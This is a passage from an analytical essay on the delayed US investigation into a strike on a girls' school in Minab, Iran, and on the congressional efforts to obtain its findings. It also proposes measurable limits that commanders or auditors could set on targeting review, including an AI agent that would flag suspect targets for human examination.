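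By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The Minab case may be more complicated, since an official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers. That would be a better reason for taking longer over the final report than for publishing nothing.

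The military also skipped a step it almost always takes after a notable strike. Analysts had completed two quick stages of damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the imagery and other intelligence. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace this review. Another of Cohen's sources said both could have happened at once.

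There is some reason to suspect a different motive. A year earlier, a similar review had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The White House and Hegseth were furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. Analysts who remember this will probably wait for an order before starting another review, and commanders may be slow to give one.

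Keeping the findings secret was also a problem during the war. Cohen's sources said Central Command "locked down" what investigators learned from their interviews, although it might have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran. American forces had hit a little over 2,000 targets by 5 March, so about 11,000 of the 13,000 were still to come. One source said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. They could have sent a short warning to everyone using the same database without deciding who was to blame.

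Congress has tried several ways to get answers. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI had played in selecting targets, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details of the Minab school strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). The draft would also require two investigations into civilian harm in Yemen, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026).

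About two dozen Democratic senators then wrote to Hegseth and Cooper asking for an unclassified account, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a further demand on 13 July. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information. In September Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that mentions the school. None of these efforts had produced the report by mid-October. The travel restriction is the only measure that would penalize Hegseth automatically, but it is in a committee's draft, which has no force until it becomes law.

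### What a commander or auditor could measure

The two campaigns suggest five ways in which checks fail under operational pressure: there are fewer reviewers, they get less time for each case, somebody loosens a threshold, several checks rely on the same bad data, and nobody records exceptions. An officer can measure all of these without waiting for an inquiry.

The median is a better measure of review time than the average, because one long review can make the average look acceptable. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of nine names and an hour on the tenth, the average is 6.3 minutes but the median is 20 seconds. Reviewers who know they are being timed may leave a case open without working on it, so the auditor should also look at how often they refuse a target.

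The age of data also needs a careful definition. It should be counted from the newest evidence that a site is military, not from the date somebody last opened the entry. An age limit works best with a requirement to compare the new image with an old one, since the Minab imagery may already have shown the fence.

An auditor can test for bad data more directly by taking a random sample of schools and hospitals from public maps and checking how the target database lists them. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could do this for every target and flag anomalies for a person to examine. An AI agent would suit this job very well. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, spending half an hour on each of those 50 would take 25 hours, or just over two 12-hour shifts. The agent could not approve anything, so its false alarms would waste some time but would not endanger anyone.

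Flags don't help if commanders can dismiss them in bulk. The databases flagged the Iranian intelligence as old, but commanders bypassed the warnings. It isn't publicly known whether they recorded their reasons or considered the sites one by one. If the system had required a separate reason for each site, bypassing the warnings would at least have taken longer than checking the intelligence.

The limits in this table are illustrative and apply to planned attacks on fixed sites. A crew that sees a missile launcher preparing to fire can't wait for a second satellite image.

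| Failure | Where it reportedly appeared | Sign to measure | Limit to set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time for each case | About 20 seconds a name in Gaza, according to unnamed officers | Median review time; share of targets refused | At most 24 approvals per reviewer in a 12-hour shift, after which the software accepts no more |
| Fewer staff | Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection office | Targets per reviewer on duty; months since staff last updated the no-strike list | The day's target list shrinks in proportion when reviewers are absent |
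| Loosened thresholds | Changing definitions of a militant and higher civilian limits in Gaza | Number of changes, and how many targets each one added | Someone outside the command approves each change after testers have checked 200 of the added names |
| Shared bad data | The database entry for Minab | Age of the newest evidence; share of targets with a second, separate source | No approval without an image less than 30 days old, compared with an earlier one, and a source outside the main database |
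| Unrecorded exceptions | Warnings bypassed before the strikes on Iran; any written reasons are unknown | Warnings raised, compared with written decisions; waivers each week | One named officer and one reason for each target, with the waiver expiring after 24 hours |

A commander might object that an enemy accepts no such limits. Küsters and Conradie share some of this concern. They think Western countries can defend strict requirements for human control only alongside international commitments that each side can verify, because otherwise one side would bear all the disadvantages. That may be true of giving up a whole class of weapon, but it is much less true of checking the date on a photograph, because the missile that hit the school did no damage to the naval base.

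The limits also need a rule for what happens after they fail. Hudson complains that nothing requires the Pentagon to pause and accept an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Pausing a whole campaign would be hard for any commander to accept, and an enemy might fake an atrocity to force a pause. A narrower rule could suspend attacks only on targets that share the suspected fault. Under this rule, Central Command would have stopped attacking fixed sites with equally old imagery after Minab until somebody rechecked them, but it could have kept attacking ships and missile launchers.
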